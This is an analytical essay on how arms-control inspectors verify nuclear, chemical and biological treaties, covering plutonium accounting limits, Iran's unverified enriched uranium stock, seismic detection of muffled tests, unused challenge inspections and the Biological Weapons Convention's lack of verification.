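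The larger the plant, the more material can go missing without the balance revealing it. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, produces 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan's Rokkasho plant was meant to produce. If the measurement error on the year's balance is 1 per cent of the throughput, the standard deviation is 80 kg. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors can raise an alarm only when the unaccounted amount exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A loss of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be twice as large, about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities. If someone took a single significant quantity, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if nobody had taken anything.

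Halving the measurement error would halve the smallest detectable loss, to about 130 kg. But to detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, the plant would have to close its material balance to within 0.03 per cent, about 33 times better than in the example.

Inspectors can also close the balance more often. With a monthly balance and the same 1 per cent error, the standard deviation is about 6.7 kg and the detectable loss in any one month is about 22 kg. These figures leave out the difficulty of measuring material in the tanks and pipes of a working plant. Twelve tests a year, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, also have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Raising the alarm level enough to bring the yearly rate back to 5 per cent increases the detectable monthly loss to about 28.5 kg. Monthly balances help much less against someone who takes a little each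 month. If a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every time, the twelve errors add up, and the standard deviation for the year is 80 kg again.

Because of these limits, inspectors at large plants supplement the balance with readings from the tanks and with cameras and radiation detectors on the routes by which plutonium could leave. They may also station people at the plant permanently. These measures can detect plutonium being removed if they cover every route. This makes the early design check important, because nobody can walk through the most radioactive parts of a reprocessing plant once it has started up.

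A large plant's accounts can be slow to reveal a loss. At Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed cell for months before staff found the leak in April 2005. The plutonium, equal to 20 significant quantities, never left the building. No available accounting method can track tonnes of separated plutonium to within one bomb's worth, so limits on how much a state may hold matter for accounting as well as for warning time.

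### Chemical plants and stockpiles

The OPCW inspects a selection of declared chemical plants rather than attempting a material balance for the whole industry. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare the plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain quantities, along with large plants that make other organic chemicals. Before the pandemic, inspectors made about 240 visits a year to the roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection, so the average plant had about a 5 per cent chance of a visit in any year. Plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals receive visits more often.

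The rules also vary with how dangerous the chemicals are. A plant that works with chemicals on the second list, which includes key ingredients of nerve agents, gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit that can last up to four days. A plant that works with chemicals on the third list gets five days' notice, and the visit normally lasts no more than one day. This list includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics. Inspectors compare production records with the declaration and walk through the plant to see whether the equipment suits the declared product. They may also take samples to test for banned agents. Five days is too short to rebuild a production line, but it may be enough to remove a small batch and clean up.

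The convention's main success is the destruction of declared weapons. Eight states declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent. Inspectors checked the stocks against the declarations, then stayed at the destruction plants during operations. They counted the munitions going in, watched machines drain them, and used instrument readings and samples to confirm that burning or chemical treatment had destroyed the agent. The United States destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky in July 2023, 16 years after the treaty's original deadline.

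Verifying destruction was simpler than monitoring a working industry. Inspectors did not have to tell permitted use from forbidden use, because the declared stock could only shrink and any of it left at the end would have been a violation. But they could confirm the destruction only of what states had declared, and Syria's declaration turned out to be incomplete.

### Iran since June 2025

IAEA inspectors once knew Iran's declared nuclear material in detail. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, recalls that the agency carried out hundreds of inspections in Iran each year, totaling more than 1,000 person-days. By early June 2025 the agency had an accurate count of the tagged cylinders that held Iran's uranium, sorted by quantity and enrichment.

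Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that when the attacks began Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 per cent material. The other 8 kg is an estimate based on what Iran had reported and how its plants had been running.

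At 60 per cent enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. Shafaq News similarly reported in June 2026 that the uranium would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Rauf says the 60 per cent material could fit into 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across. If it filled exactly 16, any two would hold more than one significant quantity.

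The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections everywhere, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Inspectors could still visit some undamaged sites until late 2025, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that favours continued pressure on Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power station, which counts as three of the 22 and runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

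Satellites have been a poor substitute for inspections. In early 2026 the agency saw vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its 60 per cent uranium. It could not tell what they were carrying, so it asked to go in. Grossi said in March that he believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was still in the tunnels. He may well be right, but no inspector has confirmed it.

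Inspectors have even less information about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to check its design the next day, but the bombing started that day and the check never took place. In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency says it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material (quoted in Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

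In the same report, the agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*), though it does not accuse Iran of doing so. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium in this form every month, but by the date of the report 17 months had passed since its last check. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that continuity of knowledge over the stock had been lost for a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told the same meeting that Bushehr was the only site his staff had inspected in the previous quarter. The board had already referred Iran to the Security Council in September.

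Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also asked the agency to keep its information confidential, after Washington offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. Grossi has dismissed the argument that a war zone is too dangerous for inspectors, since his staff have kept working at nuclear plants in Ukraine. The Jerusalem Post also reports Iran's fear that the agency would pass secrets to the countries that attacked Iran, which Grossi's argument does not address. The four Western governments say there is no technical obstacle to inspection, and the agency suggests that Iran let inspectors back in gradually.

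If Iran agreed, the old records would be a good starting point. Inspectors could match intact cylinders to their tags and measure the contents again. Damaged cylinders would be much harder to account for. Rauf expects inspectors to face unexploded bombs, toxic chemicals, and uranium that the strikes may have scattered through the rubble. At 60 per cent enrichment, one significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb, is about 42 kg of uranium, less than a tenth of the stock. If Iran reported that the bombing had dispersed a tenth of its most enriched uranium, inspectors might be unable to tell whether it had secretly kept enough for a bomb.

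## Finding undeclared weapons work: the nuclear and chemical record

Accounting, seals and cameras work only at places that inspectors know about. Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons after promising under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. With one exception, in Iraq, these governments worked where inspectors did not go. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under full safeguards. Iraq came close in August 1990, when it began preparing to take highly enriched uranium out of inspected reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

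The table shows how the best-known secret programmes came to light. The dates are approximate, because most programmes began with small experiments.

| Programme | Years hidden | First clue | Part played by inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | 9 (1982–1991) | Intelligence and a defector, after Iraq lost a war | Missed it before the war, uncovered it afterwards |
| North Korea, extra plutonium | 3 (1989–1992) | Inspectors' own samples | Found it |
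| Iran, centrifuges, including the Natanz plant | 17 (1985–2002) | Public statement by an exile group | Confirmed it and found more |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | 3 (2006–2009) | Western intelligence | Visited after Iran admitted it |
| Libya, centrifuges | 6 (1997–2003) | Intelligence and an intercepted cargo | Confirmed it after Libya confessed |
| Syria, reactor | 6 (2001–2007) | Intelligence | Found traces after Israel had bombed it |
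| Syria, chemical weapons left out of its 2013 declaration | Under 1 for the first gaps, over 11 for others | Inspectors' questions and samples | Found gaps but could not close them |

Inspectors found the first clue in only two of the seven cases. In both, a government had just filed its first declaration, and inspectors compared it with physical traces on site. In the other five, the first clue came from spies, exiles or defectors. Inspectors still mattered in those cases because other governments had little reason to accept an accusation from a rival's intelligence service until a neutral body had checked it.

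### Four cases

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, and found the declared material in order. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in neighbouring buildings that the inspectors did not enter. Negotiators had designed safeguards around declared material in the early 1970s. Baker lists experts' explanations for this focus: negotiators thought that few states could master the whole process alone, that wider searches were politically impossible, and that intelligence agencies would find any secret plant and report it, an assumption that Iraq disproved.

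After its defeat, Iraq had to let inspectors enter any site without notice, copy documents and take photographs. It first claimed to have no nuclear weapons programme. According to *IRAQ*, the Council on Foreign Relations' history of the inspections, several intelligence agencies then supplied the evidence that led inspectors to the programme. Iraqi troops fired warning shots at the unarmed inspectors, and officials removed material from sites before inspections. Even with these powers, inspectors could not get Iraq to admit to an offensive biological programme until 1995.

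North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch in 1990. Inspectors could test this because the amount of americium in separated plutonium shows how long ago it was separated. Separation removes the americium, and one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, then decays into new americium with a half-life of 14.3 years. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. The inspectors' samples indicated at least three rounds of separation, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so the declaration was false.

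The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. American satellite photographs suggested that two hidden waste sites might contain evidence of the amount, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, an extra visit that its standard agreement already allowed. North Korea refused, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the deception within months, but the other governments could not reach a lasting settlement with North Korea.

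In August 2002 an exile opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret plant at Natanz. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, credits Iranian whistleblowers with the exposure. Building the plant secretly was probably not a violation, because Iran was still under the original 180-day rule for submitting plans. But inspectors who followed up the announcement found that Iran had broken its agreement by using undeclared uranium in experiments elsewhere.

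Western intelligence agencies had watched the second plant, Fordow, for some time before Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter in September 2009. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced what they knew. The plant was inside a mountain and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW inspectors oversaw their removal and destruction. A separate OPCW team questioned officials about the declaration and took samples, and it found traces of nerve agents or their ingredients at places where Syria had declared none. Syria amended its declaration repeatedly, but the team never accepted it as accurate and complete. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved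 seven. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, the OPCW said there were more than 100 suspected sites, compared with the 27 Assad had declared. Inspectors had known for a decade that the declaration was incomplete, but they did not know how much Syria had left out.

### What a swipe can show

Handling uranium or plutonium scatters particles too small to see, and some of them survive cleaning. To find them, an inspector wipes a clean cotton cloth, about 10 cm square, over surfaces such as door frames, pipes and ventilation ducts, then seals it in two bags. Laboratories receive the cloth under a code number, so the analysts do not know which country it came from. The IAEA made this environmental sampling a routine method in 1996, after failing to detect Iraq's undeclared nuclear work.

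The laboratory first checks the whole cloth for radioactivity. It can then dissolve the sample and measure the average composition, or pick out single particles and measure each one in a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. For example, a cloth might carry 1,000 particles of natural uranium, which is about 0.72 per cent uranium-235, and one particle of the same size enriched to 60 per cent. The average would be 0.78 per cent, which suggests only slight enrichment. Measuring the particles one at a time would clearly reveal the one enriched to 60 per cent. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about five trillionths of a gram but contains some ten billion uranium atoms, which is enough to measure.

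Finding particles in a room does not show how they got there. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, until it had refurbished the building. The swipes still picked up highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the agency later found that this explained most of them. The swipes therefore exposed a secret programme and its foreign supplier, but they did not show that Iran had made bomb-grade uranium. Sampling also depends on inspectors getting into the right building.

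### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for supplementary agreements that states can accept. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) treats it as part of a pattern in which governments improve detection in bursts, after crises. A state with a protocol must report uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for buildings on a site they are already inspecting. Under a protocol, Iraq would have had to declare the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha and open them on request.

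Inspectors can also ask to visit any other location in the country to take environmental samples. If the samples do not settle the matter, inspectors may look around the site and use radiation detectors. The agency can request these visits without a formal accusation from another government.

The protocol still does not allow inspectors to go anywhere at any time. A state that is "unable" to open an undeclared location may offer access to a neighbouring one or answer the inspectors' question another way. Inspectors cannot compel scientists to give interviews, and they need the board's approval before sampling air or soil across a whole region. Their authority centres on nuclear material, but Allison and Herzog note that a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories that emit little that can be detected. A government can also decline to sign a protocol, or stop applying one, as Iran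 did in February 2021.

Iran is also the main test of the protocol so far. Following tips from states, the agency asked to visit three suspected sites. Iran refused access to two of them for months, but inspectors visited all three in 2019 and 2020 and found processed uranium in swipe samples from each. The agency later concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Inspectors had proved that undeclared work took place, but more than 15 years late. Checking is slow even in cooperative countries. At the end of 2021, the agency had not yet reached a conclusion on undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with protocols.

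### Listening for nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion is easier to find than a hidden workshop because it sends out waves that cross borders. The test-ban organisation, the CTBTO, monitors for nuclear explosions with four kinds of station.

| Kind of station | Number planned | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans, where it travels so far that few stations are enough |
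| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound in the air, below human hearing |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive dust and, at half of the stations, radioactive xenon gas |

The first three kinds show when and where something happened. Analysts locate the source by comparing when the signals arrived at several stations. Only radioactive particles or gases can prove that an explosion was nuclear. Analysts trace these back to an approximate source by running a wind model in reverse. Xenon can escape from underground through cracks, but it may take days or weeks to reach a station, and its most useful form loses half its radioactivity about every five days.

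Seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing different kinds of wave. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves. Depth also helps, because an event 30 km down is too deep to be a bomb. The comparison is reliable for large events, but for small ones the weaker waves may disappear into the background noise, and a seismologist may have only one or two usable recordings.

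The CTBTO (2026) says its network can detect tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent and above, or roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The threshold varies from place to place. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) estimates that the CTBTO's catalogue for a region of western China and its surroundings is complete only down to about magnitude 4. Computers can find weaker events by searching the recordings for the waveform of an earlier event in the same place, which lowers the threshold about tenfold. At a former test site, where old explosions can serve as the pattern, this may reveal an underground test of a few tonnes or less, but a new site has no old explosions to use for comparison.

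A country can hide a larger test by setting off the bomb in the middle of a big cavern. The pressure spreads before it reaches the walls, so less of the energy enters the rock as vibration. According to a 2012 American scientific review cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), a cavern in salt had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of up to 70, and one in hard rock would probably reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-tonne test could look like one of 6 tonnes in salt, or 10 to 20 tonnes in hard rock.

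Muffling on this scale is difficult. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton test takes a cavern about 20 metres in radius, which means digging out some 33,500 cubic metres of rock without attracting attention. In hard rock, radioactive gas may still leak out through cracks.

North Korea's six declared tests, from 2006 to 2017, are the best evidence that the network works. It detected all of them, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton and took place when the network was far from complete. The network was less consistent in detecting xenon, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear. It found xenon in Canada about two weeks after the 2006 test, none after the 2009 test, and some in Japan 55 days after the 2013 test. North Korea announced its tests and wanted the world to believe in them, so these results do not show how well the network would detect a test that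 a government tried to hide.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of muffling its tests. A colleague later said the 2020 test took place at 09:18 GMT and had a magnitude of 2.75. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

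The CTBTO responded on the day of the speech that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had recorded two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart, but that they were too weak for anyone to determine their cause from those data alone. The two statements are compatible, but neither refutes the accusation, because a muffled test of a few hundred tonnes would fall well below the network's detection threshold.

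Seismologists often estimate yield from magnitude with a formula based on Soviet tests in hard rock:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

At 2.75 this gives about 5 tonnes, close to the American estimate of 10 tonnes cited in *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from SWP, a Berlin research institute. SWP multiplies the 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 to allow for muffling, gets 200 to 400 tonnes, and argues that a yield this large suggests a nuclear explosion. This argument is circular because the yield is that large only if somebody muffled the explosion, which is part of what SWP has to prove. Without muffling, the estimate stays at 10 tonnes, which conventional explosives can produce.

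SWP also interprets the second signal as the cavern collapsing after the blast. Such a collapse would occur at the site of the blast, but the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events, which JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reproduces, are about 60 km apart. Both are roughly 100 km from China's test tunnels. The locations of such weak events are very uncertain, so the coordinates do not rule out SWP's interpretation, but they do weaken its statement that the source lay beneath the test site.

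The independent checks are also inconclusive. The Norwegian monitoring centre NORSAR found strong compressional waves, which are consistent with an explosion. But its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the signal was weak, came from a single station and could still have been natural (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test and saw no significant change, though China could have used another part of the site (*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). They think the area's salt would be suitable for muffling an explosion, while Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. The public evidence makes an explosion plausible but doesn't prove that it was nuclear. The US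 government may have better evidence that it has not published.

The United States has since tried to improve its own detection. On 30 September it set off conventional explosives with tracer materials in a Nevada tunnel to study muffled blasts (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*, The Straits Times, 2026). An inspection in China would probably be more informative. Inspectors could look for aftershocks and gas soon after a test, and could still drill for radioactive debris years later. The treaty allows such inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, but it cannot take effect until nine more countries, including China and the United States, ratify it.

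Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reports that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in the organisation's inspection exercise in Namibia this autumn. It was the third on this scale, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to the CTBTO (2025).

### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention already has the power that the test-ban organisation is waiting for. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The suspect government gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, 31 of 41, vote to do so within 12 hours. The government may cover unrelated secrets and negotiate over access, but it must let the team inside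 the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival. It may have five days between the warning and the search, although inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not request one when a great power backs the suspect. That fits Syria, which Russia protected in the Security Council. But unwillingness to accuse cannot fully explain the lack of requests, because the United States has publicly accused both Iran and Russia of breaking the convention without requesting an inspection of either.

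The risk of embarrassment if an inspection finds nothing may be a bigger deterrent to the accuser. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site is illegal, and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of finding proof if it is, since the suspect has days to clean up. The chance of finding proof is then only 40 per cent. If the inspectors find none, the probability that the site is illegal is still 67 per cent, but the suspect could present the result as proof of innocence. The accuser might also have to reveal intelligence sources to justify the request, and could expect the suspect to request an inspection in return. Governments have less confrontational options, such as asking for clarification or a voluntary visit. After almost 30 years without a challenge inspection, the first request would also look like a serious escalation.

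Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a different arrangement for a future AI treaty, in which anomalies in monitoring data, such as unexplained computing activity, would automatically trigger an inspection. No state would have to make an accusation, which would remove much of the political difficulty. If the data came from the treaty's own sensors, this would also protect inspectors from the charge of acting for a rival state. Arms-control treaties with a fixed yearly quota of inspections have a similar effect, since a visit doesn't imply suspicion.

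But an automatic trigger needs a threshold, and the Chinese case shows how hard it would be to choose one. The events of June 2020 would have been too weak to set off a trigger at the test-ban network's 500-tonne level. When Kitov searched three days of recordings from the surrounding region for much weaker signals, he found 30 candidate events, most of them probably mining blasts. A trigger that sensitive would have required about ten inspections a day. A government could also stay just below a published threshold, or set off harmless anomalies until the inspectors ran out of money and patience.

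The proposal looks more workable if the government first has a fixed time to explain an anomaly. An inspection would follow unless the explanation satisfied technical staff or a large majority of members voted to stop the inspection. The IAEA already asks for explanations before it asks for access, but without a strict deadline. Member states would still have to agree on the threshold, though they could do so before anyone knew which country it would affect. They would also have to decide what to do if a government refused inspectors access, as North Korea did in 1993.

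### Programmes that nobody found

The table of secret programmes includes only exposed ones, which makes detection look quicker than it is. Suppose many programmes start in the same year and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposure every year. On average they would stay hidden for ten years. But after the first ten years an observer would know of only about 65 per cent of them, and the average time to exposure for those would be 4.6 years, because it would leave out the programmes that were still hidden.

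Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have escaped notice entirely. A government that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. Israel and South Africa are partial exceptions to the first reason. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and admitted this only in 1993. Both reasons apply less well to chemical stocks, which a government may want to keep secret until it uses them, and to small nuclear tests, which are valuable for the data they produce.

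The same gap affects judgements about the Additional Protocol. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while applying the protocol. That could be because the protocol deterred such attempts, because the governments that accepted it never wanted a bomb, or because inspectors missed a plant.

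## Monitoring biological research and weapons

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much missing plutonium should worry them, but no such figure exists for microbes, because they multiply. Thirty doublings turn one cell into about a billion, so a scientist could take a trace from a registered collection, leave the records in order, and grow a large stock later.

Inspectors can learn little from equipment either, because the same machines and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, as Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. According to Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, early arms-control efforts even considered restricting breweries. A weapons laboratory also emits no radiation or seismic waves that a distant sensor could detect.

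The Biological Weapons Convention separates legal from illegal work mainly by its purpose. Members may keep any microbe or toxin for protective or other peaceful purposes, but only in types and quantities that those purposes justify. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this the general purpose criterion and notes that it covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. Inspectors therefore have to judge intent, which is difficult because a researcher testing an anthrax vaccine and a weapons designer both need live anthrax. Around 1999 the Pentagon had a small germ plant built in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to learn whether such a plant would be detectable. American officials considered the project defensive, but they would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Iran.

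### A ban without inspectors

Britain's first draft of the treaty, in 1969, would have let the United Nations investigate alleged attacks. The final text of 1972 does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they doubted the weapons' military value. President Nixon had already given up America's biological weapons, and a rival's secret stock seemed unlikely to decide a war. Lewis still considers biological weapons easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker.

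The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. From about 1973, much of the work was done by Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The first public clue was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which some American scientists found plausible. Independent researchers could not investigate in the city until 1992, when they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

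By then two insiders had described the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet some 16 years passed before a senior insider defected.

A smaller programme might never produce a defector. Suppose every employee has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of telling a foreign government about the programme. With 30,000 employees, the chance that at least one does so is about 26 per cent in a year and 99 per cent over 16 years. With 50 employees, it is less than 1 per cent over the same 16 years. Real employees do not decide independently, and some know far more than others, but a state that needs fewer people for the work runs less risk of exposure.

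CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That may be right, but the evidence covers only programmes that have been exposed.

### Visits and the failed protocol

Pasechnik's account led to the first inspections. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites and left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. Their hosts denied it, but Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme the next year. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, and that visits to military sites would follow.

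The civilian visits took place in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited private plants, including some owned by the American drug company Pfizer, which made the American industry warier of inspection. Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The three governments had postponed writing the rules for military visits until after the civilian ones, and then could not agree on what the rules should be. By the mid-1990s the process had stalled, and the doubts that had prompted it remained.

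Meanwhile, the treaty's members had asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. In 1992 and 1993 the group assessed 21 measures, including satellite photography, literature searches, declarations, audits, interviews and sampling. It found that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could be useful. Supporters could read the report as encouragement, but the group did not estimate detection probabilities, so sceptics could point out that nobody knew how well any combination would work.

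Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 and had produced a draft of about 200 pages by spring 2001. Under the draft, states would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, their vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new organisation would visit randomly chosen declared sites with about two weeks' notice, and the host would decide how much the visitors saw. The organisation could also ask a state to clarify its declaration, and it would have more powers when investigating a suspected violation.

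The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001 and said that no rewriting could make it acceptable. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that an approach designed for other weapons did not suit biology. A violator would work at an undeclared site or clean up a declared one, and visits that found nothing would then give other countries false confidence. Visitors might also pick up trade secrets or learn where American biodefence was weak. Washington also feared that some members would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment.

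The draft's supporters replied that they wanted declarations that governments could compare with their own intelligence, and an established right to investigate when the two did not match. They said random visits were never meant to catch a violator in the act. In response to concerns about secrets, they pointed out that the host controlled access during random visits and that the chemical industry was already subject to more intrusive inspections. Critics of the US decision also complained that American negotiators had pushed for weaker visits before the United States rejected the draft partly for being weak.

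The Americans had a good case against random visits. Suppose a country declares 100 sites, receives five visits a year, and has a secret weapons project at one of them. If visitors to that site have a 20 per cent chance of noticing something wrong, the yearly probability of detection is 1 per cent. If the project is at an undeclared site, the probability is zero. These figures do not apply to investigations that follow a defector's account or an intercepted order, because inspectors then already know which building to enter. The United States gave up these investigations too when it rejected the whole draft.

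Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged information each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. But the exchange is voluntary, and in recent years only about half of the members have taken part. Nobody checks whether the information they submit is correct or complete.

### Iraq's growth medium

Six years before the protocol failed, UN inspectors had used accounting to expose a biological weapons programme in Iraq. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which oversaw Iraq's disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War, had found no stock of biological weapons, and Iraq admitted only to some defensive research. The inspectors turned to growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow microbes. Unlike microbes, medium does not multiply, so a large programme needs tonnes of it. Iraq had bought its medium abroad, and the purchases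 had left invoices.

Suppliers' records and information from Israel showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said it was for testing patients' samples in hospitals. But its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the 1988 imports would have lasted almost two centuries, and medium spoils within years. Much of it also came in large drums, while hospitals use small packs. About 17 tonnes were missing, which Iraq blamed on rioters.

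Because Iraq could not explain the figures, it admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but it denied putting them into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads only after he defected.

The method worked because Iraq's legitimate need was small and easy to estimate. If another country's drug companies used 5,000 tonnes of medium a year, and inspectors knew that figure to within 2 per cent, the uncertainty would be 100 tonnes and an extra 39 tonnes would not stand out. Such a country might also make its own medium and leave no import records. The inspectors in Iraq also had the backing of the Security Council, which had imposed them on a defeated state and could keep sanctions in place until it answered their questions,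 yet the admission still took four years.

### Where the talks stand

On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, reminded members of the Biological Weapons Convention that they still have no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The treaty's support unit has four staff members, one of them temporary, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs about 500 people. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* describes Russia and North Korea as known to have offensive biological programmes. Both countries are members of the treaty and deny having such programmes. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories and made the only formal complaint to the Security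 Council in the treaty's history. The council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of seven topics. The group decides by consensus, and it missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. Its main proposal on verification is to create another working group. Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations of alleged violations, and possibly a permanent organisation. It would report to the review conference due in 2032. In August 2026 the chair suggested looking for decisions that could take effect at the next review conference, in 2027.

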